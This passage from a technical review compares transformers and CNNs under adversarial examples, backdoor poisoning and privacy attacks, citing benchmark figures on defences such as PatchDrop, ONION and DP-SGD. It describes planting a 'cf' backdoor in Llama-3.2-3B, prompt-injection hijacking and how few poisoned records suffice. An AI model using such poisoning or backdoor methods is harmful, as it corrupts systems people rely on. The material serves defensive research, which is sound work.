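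The benchmark by Li, Guo and colleagues suggests that the strength of the attack matters too. With the basic attack, the other models' accuracy was 88 per cent when the ResNet-50 surrogate was trained normally and 47 per cent when it was adversarially trained. With the stronger attack, the normally trained surrogate was more effective, reducing accuracy to 36 per cent compared with 43 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Anyone testing a defence, or attacking a model without knowing how it was trained, would do best to try both kinds of surrogate.

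### Randomized smoothing and verification

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower accuracy further. Some methods instead prove that no perturbation within a given limit can change the model's answer. Randomized smoothing does this for any classifier, since it uses only the classifier's answers.

The method adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer is then certain to stay the same for any perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

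R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. However the classifier divides up the space of images, such a move can't lower the first probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) or raise the second above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds meet when r equals R, so up to that point the leading class must stay ahead. Nothing in the argument depends on whether f is a CNN or a transformer.

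The classifier has to cope with noise, which an ordinary one may not do. Shao and colleagues put a separate denoising network in front of each pretrained model, so they didn't have to retrain the classifiers. They found that ViTs could be certified to a significantly higher standard than CNNs. As in their other tests, the models were public ones that had been trained separately, so differences in training recipe may again account for some of the gap.

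The guaranteed radius can be very small. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.32 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, about 19 times the radius. Guaranteeing the prediction against that change, with the same probabilities, would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.8, which would obscure the image. The method also needs many runs of the model for each answer, often thousands. Since the probabilities are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

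Exact verification avoids sampling but has to follow the calculation through every layer. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on and passes its value along, or off and returns zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, so a solver can in principle check every combination. But the number of combinations grows so quickly that the problem is intractable in general even for very small networks, as Djilani and colleagues note.

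Attention makes verification even harder because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and then applies a softmax. There is no finite list of linear cases to check, so verifiers have to use upper and lower bounds, which can be loose. Suppose a query and a key both equal the same unknown number between −1 and 1. Their product is a square, so it lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. This looseness carries over from each layer to the next, and after a dozen layers the bounds may be too wide to prove anything. Mahmood and colleagues mention that the researchers who designed one verification method for transformers left out BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than current ones, because they couldn't get tight bounds for a model of its size.

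### From images to text

PGD works on images because a small step produces another valid image, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small step well. A language model also turns each token into a vector, and an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient with respect to that vector. But a slightly altered vector corresponds to no token. The attacker has to switch to another token's vector, which may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect.

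Gradient-based attacks on text use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on the candidates to see which one works. With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 37,000, there are about 740,000 ways to change a single token, so the search can try only a small fraction of them in each round. A failed attack may have missed a prompt that works, so a low attack success rate on a language model is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate on an image classifier.

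Shao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which transformers usually withstood word and character substitutions better than older text models did. Those results don't support the claim about ViTs, because replacing a word is very different from shifting every pixel by a tiny amount.

Developers have nevertheless borrowed several defences from vision. In adversarial training for a language model, they collect successful attack prompts and train the model to respond safely to them. In the prompt-injection experiment described earlier, attackers could still hijack the retrained models in many of the difficult tasks, and their success rate depended on which tool had supplied the training attacks. Image classifiers are similarly vulnerable to kinds of perturbation missing from their training, but this weakness is harder to fix with text because nobody can list every kind of prompt an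 attacker might write.

Filtering the input before it reaches the model is another defence with a long history in vision. ONION, described earlier, works this way and stopped most of the backdoor attacks on Llama-3.2-3B. But the trigger in that test was a meaningless string, the easiest kind for such a filter to catch.

Randomized smoothing has a text version too. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. These changes can break an attack string that works only when every character is right. But any guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, and an attacker may rewrite the entire prompt in fluent language that still works with a few typing errors. Adaptive attacks later broke most of the language-model defences that researchers tested.

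## Backdoor attacks and defences on transformers

A backdoor attacker has to make the model learn a trigger, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has. A transformer might therefore resist a backdoor attack by failing to learn the trigger, or it might learn the trigger but store it in a part of the network that defences built for CNNs don't check. Standard attacks succeed on ViTs about as often as on CNNs, so transformers usually do learn the trigger, but the defences have carried over much less well than the attacks.

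### How a model learns a trigger

BadNets, a 2017 attack that backdoor studies still use more than almost any other, pastes a small pattern into a fixed place in the image. If x is the clean image, Δ is the pattern, and the mask m is one where the pattern goes and zero elsewhere, the poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Other attacks use triggers that cover the whole image. Blended mixes in a faint picture, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BPP reduces the number of colours. A dirty-label attack then works as follows:

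1. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and gives them all the same label, the target class.
2. The victim trains a model on the mixture in the usual way.
3. The poisoned images show cats, lorries and ships, so no ordinary feature predicts their shared label. The model can reduce its loss on all of them by learning to respond to the trigger.
4. The clean images still reward correct classification, so accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

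*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, measured the third step on a ResNet-18 variant. The gradients from poisoned images were far more similar to one another than the gradients from clean images were, and they were larger, especially early in training. As a result, the model usually learned the trigger before the objects. BadNets was an exception, as the loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the backdoor worked well in the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that random changes to the training images often damaged its small trigger patch.

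Nothing in these steps depends on convolution. A ViT trained on the same mixture has the same incentive to learn the trigger.

### Standard attacks on vision transformers

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, compared two transformers with three CNNs. They fine-tuned models pretrained on the same large image collection, using data with less than 10 per cent of the images poisoned. The table gives the ASR of BadNets. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images, and BiT is a large ResNet.

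| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.0% | 95.8% | 88.6% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

WaNet succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on every model and dataset. Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and perhaps slightly more vulnerable to patches. The differences are too small to support the claim about patches, except in the comparison with VGG11.

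Attacks become less reliable when the attacker poisons fewer images. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied ViTs released by BackdoorBench. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, some had an ASR of only 40 to 70 per cent, and the study excluded lower poisoning rates because those attacks generally failed. One attack, which hides its trigger in the slowly varying part of the image, did not exceed an ASR of 5 per cent on any available ViT.

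These failures don't show that ViTs need more poison than CNNs. Abad and colleagues ran five attacks on undefended models as a baseline for testing defences. The table gives the attacks' average ASR on CIFAR-100, mostly over poisoning rates of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 per cent. AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
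|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Blended | 49.6% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | 45.3% | 47.9% | 34.2% | 45.5% |
| AdvDoor | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| Narcissus | 82.4% | 84.0% | 61.3% | 47.2% |

If the BadNets average for the ViT covers the four poisoning rates equally, the attack must have succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time even at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent (250 images). WaNet was unreliable on all four networks, so its weakness comes from the trigger rather than the ViT. Blended worked far better on the ViT than on the CNNs, and Narcissus worked worse.

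Attention may not explain either difference. The ViT classified 91 per cent of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 71 to 79 per cent for the CNNs in most of the runs, which suggests that it was pretrained. On ImageNet, the attack results hardly differed between the four architectures. BadNets succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on each, and AdvDoor and Narcissus failed on all of them.

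### What the defences assume

Many of the best-known defences remove parts of the network. Fine-Pruning (2018) runs clean images through a CNN, deletes the channels that barely activate, and fine-tunes what is left. It assumes that the backdoor occupies separate units that stay mostly inactive until the trigger appears. Three other pruning methods in BackdoorBench (ANP, EP and BNP) need information from batch-normalisation layers, so they can't run on a standard ViT.

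Replacing channels with another unit doesn't fully solve the problem. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in this stream need not line up with individual coordinates. If a backdoor feature in a base-size ViT were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, deleting a tenth of them would leave about 95 per cent of the feature's length and damage every other feature that uses those coordinates. A defender can still prune the hidden units inside each layer, where features may line up better with individual units, but that is a new method and needs its own test.

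Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which raised false alarms on many clean public models, needs only gradients for its search, so it can run on a ViT. Its main assumption is that the trigger is small, and WaNet violates that assumption on any architecture. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several architectures but missed Narcissus. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks.

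A related group of defences relies on a link between backdoors and adversarial examples. In earlier experiments, mostly on CNNs, PGD attacks on a backdoored model tended to push clean images into the target class, which revealed the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues found that this happened much less often in ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, with only 0.2 per cent of images ending up in the target class for a Blended backdoor and at most 4.1 per cent for a WaNet backdoor. Their CIFAR-10 results were closer to the earlier ones. The number of classes may therefore matter more than the architecture, since with 100 classes there are many more wrong classes that PGD can push an image into.

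Fine-tuning defences assume that a little training on clean data will overwrite the backdoor. This assumption isn't tied to a particular architecture, but whether it holds depends on how well the model already fits the clean data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ResNets on a clean 5 per cent of the training set. As the poisoning rate increased, the ASR after fine-tuning rose and then fell sharply. In one attack with 5 per cent poisoning, the model already classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed its weights. With 10 per cent poisoning, it classified only 92 per cent correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more and weakened the backdoor. A pretrained ViT usually fits clean data very well, so fine-tuning may change its weights too little to remove the backdoor, but none of these studies tested that explanation on a ViT.

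Defences that filter the training data rely on poisoned records standing out, either because the model learns them sooner or because they form a cluster among its internal features. Such defences can fail on CNNs too. ABL, a defence from 2021, sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest and later makes the model unlearn them. When Wu and colleagues ran it against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, but none were at 5 per cent.

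Pretraining may make poisoned images easier to filter out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 with those of a randomly initialised one. Images poisoned by BadNets formed a fairly separate group in the pretrained network but mixed with the clean images in the other. Since people usually fine-tune ViTs from pretrained weights, a filter may do better on a ViT than on a small CNN because of pretraining rather than attention.

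Zhu and colleagues make different use of the speed at which models learn triggers. They add a short side branch between the input and the classifier, encourage it to learn the trigger during training, and then remove the branch. On a small ResNet variant, this cut the average ASR of five attacks from 90.8 to 0.5 per cent. The method doesn't depend on convolution, and they also designed a branch for ViTs. However, the defender has to control the training, so the method can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

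### The same defences on four architectures

Abad and colleagues ran the broadest test of how these methods work across different networks. Their 2,798 successful runs covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the four architectures in the table of attacks. They kept each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are.

Architecture had the clearest effect on Trap and Replace, a defence that lures the backdoor into the classification head, the last part of the network, and then replaces that head with one fine-tuned on clean images. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the attack success rate to about 7 per cent on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51 per cent on ViT-B/16. Without the defence, the simple average was 75 per cent on DenseNet and 77 per cent on the ViT. Abad and colleagues think the method had been tuned for CNNs. On MNIST, many defences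 left the CNNs' accuracy high but lowered the ViT's considerably.

Changing the dataset had even larger effects. The table gives averages over architectures and attacks when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to retrain the original, I-BAU unlearns adversarial perturbations, and BadExpert flags suspicious inputs. Metasift searches the poisoned dataset for a clean subset.

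| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

NAD was one of the best defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it left the model with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The ASR of 50 per cent therefore means little, since a model that predicts the same class for every image has an ASR of 100 per cent if that class is the target and zero otherwise. PDB, the other leading defence on CIFAR-100, didn't finish on ImageNet within the time limit.

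Metasift was the only defence that combined a very low ASR with high accuracy on ImageNet, and it did so on all four architectures, with accuracy of about 66 to 80 per cent. It selects data instead of altering a particular part of the network, which may explain why the architecture mattered so little. But its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6 per cent, even on unpoisoned data. This may be because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,300 for ImageNet, so a small clean subset of CIFAR-100 may contain too few images to learn from.

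These results suggest that whether a model remains usable after the defence depends more on the dataset than on the architecture. NAD and I-BAU destroyed accuracy on ImageNet for every network. The architecture still matters on a given dataset, as the gap between 7 and 51 per cent shows. The size of individual gaps is uncertain, because when Abad and colleagues repeated one ResNet-18 experiment ten times, ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

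BackdoorBench provides a check because it includes results for one architecture on several datasets. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, using PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, four datasets, and poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. This produced 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. They score a defence by

effectiveness = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2

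counting any negative fall as zero. A perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. With PreAct-ResNet18 and 5 per cent poisoning, most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB.

The number of training images is unlikely to be the main reason, since Tiny ImageNet has 100,000, only twice as many as CIFAR-100. It also has 200 classes, and Wu and colleagues found that defences were worse at restoring the correct label of a triggered image when a dataset had more classes. "Dataset size" therefore loosely describes several differences, including the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and settings chosen for easier data. Re-tuning NAD on ImageNet would show how much its settings contributed to its collapse.

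The benchmark's detailed comparison of architectures covers only its three CNNs. Attacks whose trigger varies from image to image generally worked less well on VGG19 than on PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which VGG19 lacks, amplify the backdoor signal. ViTs also have residual connections, so if this explanation is right, they share the weakness. Karayalçin and colleagues cite the benchmark's CIFAR-100 results as evidence that defences that work well on CNNs do much worse on ViTs.

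### Defences based on patches

Doan and colleagues looked for a defence that would use the ViT's structure. Before the model processes an image, they divide it into a grid and either delete randomly chosen squares (PatchDrop) or rearrange the squares at random (PatchShuffle).

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a ViT's accuracy on clean images fell only slightly when PatchDrop removed almost half of the image. The attack success rate of a patch trigger fell sharply when PatchDrop removed much less. CNNs lost much more clean accuracy than the ViT, while the backdoor remained more effective. Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs base their predictions on smaller regions of the image.

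PatchShuffle had the opposite effect on ViTs. It greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, but a trigger spread over the whole picture kept working. The defence therefore applies each change many times and counts how often the model's answer changes:

- With PatchDrop, an answer that changes unusually often suggests a patch trigger.
- With PatchShuffle, an answer that stays the same unusually often suggests a trigger spread over the whole image.

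The defender needs some clean images but does not need to know the trigger. The defender must also run the model many times for each input, which may be too slow for a busy service.

Doan and colleagues report that this defence handles both kinds of trigger, but Karayalçin and colleagues describe it and another ViT-specific defence as effective only against patches, and point to later attacks designed to evade such detectors. Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly, without poisoning any data. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, explain that one such method for CNNs doesn't carry over directly to ViTs because attention mixes the patches, but report that their ViT version withstood both classical and patch-based defences.

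### One direction that controls the backdoor

If a ViT doesn't keep its backdoor in a few separate units, a defender needs another way to find it. Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger, ran both through a backdoored ViT, and averaged the difference between the activations at each layer:

r = (1/n) Σ (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

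The objects in the pictures cancel out, so r represents mainly the trigger. The team then tested whether r causes the backdoor behaviour or is only correlated with it, using 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Adding r to the activations of clean images, at the most suitable layer, made the models assign 93.7 per cent of them to the target class. Subtracting r from the activations of triggered images restored the correct classification for 53.8 per cent.

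A permanent edit worked better. The team changed each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The edited layer can no longer write anything in the direction r̂. If r̂ were (1, 0) and a layer used to write (3, 4), it would now write (0, 4). Average ASR fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while clean accuracy slipped only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. The one failure was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. In every other case ASR fell below 5 per cent.

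This is strong evidence that a single direction controls most of these backdoors, but it isn't yet a defence. The calculation needs pairs of images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding the direction automatically as future work.

The experiments also show where in the network a ViT recognises a trigger. For patch triggers and other fixed patterns, the signal starts in particular image tokens and reaches the class token only in later layers. Subtle triggers such as WaNet's reach the class token earlier, probably because each image patch contains enough of the distortion to reveal the trigger. Tests on DeiT and Swin gave similar results. These findings might help to explain why Trap and Replace did badly on the ViT. If the layers below the replaced head already turn the trigger into a strong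 signal, a new head could still respond to it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Karayalçin and colleagues used the same idea to build a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It checks whether a model's early layers write unusually strongly in the direction that raises the score of one class, and flags the model if the top class exceeds the runner-up by more than three standard deviations. It takes about a minute per model and easily found WaNet and BPP backdoors, but it failed on patch triggers. A model's owner could combine it with PatchDrop, which is strongest against patches. An attacker who controls the training and knows about the detector could avoid it fairly easily.

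### Two defences on a language model

Waheed and colleagues planted the "cf" backdoor described earlier by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They put the trigger at a random position in each poisoned film review and ran every experiment five times.

ONION deletes a word if removing it makes the sentence much easier for a language model to predict. Waheed and colleagues applied it to both the training and test reviews, and it deleted "cf" from every triggered test review in every run.

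That explains why ASR stayed near 8 per cent whether the attacker had poisoned 6 reviews or 3,367. The remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes, because the trigger no longer reaches the model, and the model still misclassifies about 6 per cent of clean reviews.

DP-SGD limits the influence of every training record, including poisoned ones, without detecting triggers. The strength of the protection depends on a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. The table gives ASR for two budgets.

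| Poisoned reviews | No defence | Budget of 8 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The change occurs because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately. Poisoned reviews all push the model towards the same association, so their clipped gradients add up while the noise stays the same. If an attacker poisoned 67 of the 67,349 reviews, a batch of 1,000 would contain one poisoned review on average, and the noise could hide its effect. If the attacker poisoned 3,367, the batch would contain an average of 50 pushing the model in the same direction.

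Waheed and colleagues connect this pattern to a theorem about poisoning. To make an attack τ times less costly for the attacker's purposes, that is, to bring the model τ times closer to the attacker's goal, the attacker must alter at least

(1/ε) ln τ

records, where ε is the privacy budget. The formula correctly predicts that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. But for a tenfold gain it guarantees only that the attacker needs three records when the budget is 1, and a single record when the budget is 8. The protection measured against 67 records therefore goes far beyond the guarantee, and another attack with the same number of records might do better.

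The defence also lowers accuracy on clean reviews. With a budget of 8, accuracy was at most 2 points below the 95.8 per cent of an ordinary model, and with a budget of 1 it was up to 7.6 points below. Earlier studies on simple models and small networks disagree about whether DP-SGD helps. In one, private models were sometimes more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. Another attributed the benefit to clipping alone, at budgets too loose to give a meaningful guarantee.

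Both results come from one model, one dataset with two classes, and one meaningless trigger word. ONION could easily miss a trigger that is a common phrase or a style of writing, since neither would make a sentence surprising. DP-SGD doesn't rely on the trigger looking odd, but it might fail with fewer poisoned examples if the trigger were easier to learn. Neither experiment tested a model that generates text, where an attacker could plant much more complicated behaviour than a wrong label.

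### How many poisoned records an attacker needs

Most of these studies report the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data, but the number of poisoned records can be more informative. In the Llama experiment, the 67 reviews that planted a nearly perfect backdoor made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

An attacker may not need more poisoned samples as the model grows. Karayalçin and colleagues cite work by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who reported that poisoning attacks on language models need a nearly constant number. If so, an attacker wouldn't need more poisoned records for a larger dataset, and a poisoning rate that looks negligible could still be dangerous. Sixty-seven records would be one in a thousand of the film reviews, but only one in a million of a dataset with 67 million records.

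It isn't clear whether the same is true of ViTs. Abad and colleagues and BackdoorBench each tested only one size of ViT, and the trigger made a large difference. At Abad and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate, BadNets needed only 250 poisoned images to implant a backdoor, while some of the public ViTs Karayalçin and colleagues examined had weak backdoors after training on 500. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would have to train several sizes of ViT with the same recipe, trigger and number of poisoned images.

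If an attack needs the same number of poisoned records however large the dataset is, a filter that discards a fixed percentage of the data would lose more clean records for each poisoned one it caught as the dataset grew. DP-SGD, by contrast, might do better on a larger dataset, because fewer poisoned records would appear in each batch. The Llama experiment did not test this, because it varied only the number of poisoned reviews.

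## Membership inference and data reconstruction on transformers

Privacy attacks exploit the traces that ordinary training records leave in a model. The best-known comparison of CNNs and transformers concludes that transformers leak more about their training data. Its measurements point that way, but other experiments suggest that how a model is trained matters far more than its architecture. Membership inference has proved difficult on large language models, the most widely used transformers.

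### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and found that it was right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were training images. Some images are so easy that any decent model classifies them confidently, even without training on them.

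LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed instead, compares each record with its own baseline:

1. The attacker trains many imitation models, also known as shadow models, on random halves of a similar dataset. Half of the models train on the record in question and half don't.
2. For each model, the attacker notes the confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near zero and one, whereas φ roughly follows a bell curve.
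3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the real model, computes its φ and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

The attacker flags the record as a training member if Λ exceeds a threshold high enough to keep false positives rare. If the two curves are accurate, no other test based only on φ can detect members more often at the same false-positive rate.

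Suppose the real model is 99 per cent confident about an unusual photograph of a lorry, so that φ = log 99 ≈ 4.6. Imitation models that trained on the photograph average 5, the others average 2, and both standard deviations are 1. Then

Λ = exp(−(4.6 − 5)²/2 + (4.6 − 2)²/2) ≈ 27

so this confidence is 27 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. For a very ordinary photograph of a lorry, the averages might be 6 and 5.5. The same 99 per cent confidence then gives Λ ≈ 0.56, which is weak evidence against membership.

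A simpler version uses only imitation models that never trained on the record, and measures how often they are this confident. For the unusual lorry, that is about 0.5 per cent of the time, which would be too often to identify it as training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. In tests with equal numbers of imitation models, this version's true-positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

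LiRA needs only the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, so it works on a transformer without modification. Carlini and colleagues tested it on one, a small GPT-2 language model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA identified 1.4 per cent of the model's training sentences, compared with 8.4 per cent of the training images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 27.6 per cent for a CIFAR-100 ResNet.

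### Reconstructing an image from its gradient

Gradient inversion, the attack on federated learning described earlier, is an optimisation problem. Given the gradient from a private image x with label y, the attacker searches for an image x* whose gradient matches it:

minimise over x*: ‖∇L(x*, y) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

Here L is the model's loss and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since the attacker knows the weights, they can search by following the gradient with respect to the pixels of x*.

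The search can succeed because a layer's gradient contains its input. If a unit computes w·x + b, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to its output, then the gradient for w is δx and the gradient for b is δ. With an input of (0.2, 0.7) and δ = 3, the participant sends (0.6, 2.1) and 3, and dividing the first by the second gives the input exactly. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position and adds up the gradients from all of them, so this division doesn't recover the input.

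Zhang and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 11.3 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 27 per cent of the brightness range, and 36.2 decibels to about 1.5 per cent.

### ResNets compared with Swin transformers

Zhang and colleagues applied both attacks to two pairs of models of similar size. The table gives LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the quality of the images reconstructed by gradient inversion.

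| Model | LiRA, CIFAR-10 | LiRA, CIFAR-100 | Gradient inversion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.15% | 23.75% | 11.3 dB |
| Swin-T | 3.68% | 28.52% | 36.2 dB |
| ResNet-101 | 3.33% | 21.25% | 11.6 dB |
| Swin-S | 3.75% | 31.02% | 37.9 dB |

Gradient inversion recovered close copies of the images from the Swin transformers but little that was recognisable from the ResNets. Reconstructions from two other CNNs scored about 14 to 15 decibels, while those from two other transformers scored 24 to 26, so the pattern isn't specific to Swin.

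The gap in membership inference is much smaller. It was about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, not much more than the variation between runs, but five to ten points on CIFAR-100, which is too large to be noise. On CIFAR-10, the older attack that trains a small network on class scores was right 69.0 per cent of the time on Swin-T and 63.9 per cent on ResNet-50. For the larger pair of models, the figures were almost equal, at 64.1 and 63.2 per cent.

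The team also tried to infer people's race from the internal features of models trained to recognise gender, and again did better with Swin-T (73.1 per cent against 68.5). But these models recognised gender correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so the result may not apply to well-trained models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than CNNs and that attention is a main reason. They argue that attention covers the whole image at once, which lets the model absorb more information, memorise more and therefore leak more. They write this argument as a series of inequalities, but they assume rather than derive that a wider view leads to more memorisation and that more memorisation leads to more leakage.

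### Whether attention is responsible

The same study gives good evidence that attention is not the main cause. ConvNeXt-T, the modern CNN, is about as large as Swin-T but has no attention. The older membership attack was more accurate on ConvNeXt-T (74.7 per cent) than on Swin-T (69.0 per cent). Gradient inversion reached 31.9 decibels on ConvNeXt-T, far closer to its result on Swin-T than to its result on ResNet-50.

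Zhang and colleagues then turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step and repeated the gradient inversion after each change. The table shows the main steps, each of which keeps the earlier changes.

| Network | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.6 dB |
| First layer cuts the image into patches | 13.0 dB |
| Activation and pooling removed from the input layers | 15.4 dB |
| GELU replaces ReLU | 12.4 dB |
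| Only one activation function left in each block | 29.9 dB |
| Layer normalisation replaces batch normalisation | 36.9 dB |
| Finished ConvNeXt-T | 31.9 dB |

By the step that introduced layer normalisation, a network without attention gave slightly better reconstructions than Swin-T. Removing activation functions made the largest difference. Functions such as ReLU discard information about the input, which may be why having fewer of them helps the attacker. The team tried the full sequence of changes in only one order, so the size of each improvement could depend on that order, but none of the improvements required attention.

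In another experiment, the attacker received the gradients from only one kind of layer in a transformer.

| Gradients available | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 43.7 dB | 36.2 dB |
| Input layers | 67.4 dB | 34.4 dB |
| Attention layers | 39.6 dB | 17.7 dB |
| Fully connected layers inside the blocks | 37.0 dB | 17.1 dB |
| Normalisation layers | 36.6 dB | 16.7 dB |
| Output layers | 19.0 dB | 11.7 dB |

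Zhang and colleagues emphasise that attention layers ranked highest among the layers after the input. However, they were only 2.6 decibels ahead of the fully connected layers in ViT-B and 0.6 ahead in Swin-T, differences about as large as the variation between reconstructions or smaller. The input layers were ahead of the attention layers by 28 decibels in ViT-B and 17 in Swin-T.

A short calculation suggests why a ViT's input layers leak so much. Let W be the matrix that converts each patch xₚ into a token. The gradient for the position vector added to that token is δₚ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token. The gradient for W is Σₚ δₚxₚᵀ. An attacker with both gradients knows every δₚ and can solve linear equations for the patches. This works for a single image if the δₚ are linearly independent, which is possible when there are fewer patches than numbers in a token (196 and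 768 in a base-size ViT). Swin normally has no such position vectors, which may be why its input layers leaked less.

Gradients from ViT-B's input layers alone also gave a better reconstruction than the full gradient, which includes them. The other layers' gradients can't remove information about the image, so they must have made the search harder. Poor reconstructions from ResNets therefore don't prove that their gradients lack information about the images. A search designed for ResNets might recover more.

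Sharing unprotected gradients from a transformer in federated learning is still risky, although realistic settings make the attack much harder, as noted earlier. The attack doesn't apply to a finished model or a chatbot, because users never receive the gradients of its training examples.

### The recipe and the overfitting

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models for membership inference with the same recipe: the AdamW optimiser, 300 passes through the data, and augmentation with Mixup and CutMix. Sharing a recipe removes one difference between the models, but this one is typical of modern transformers and may suit a ResNet badly. Their ResNet-50 classified 87 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in the LiRA experiment, whereas the ResNet that Carlini and colleagues trained on half of the dataset reached 92 per cent.

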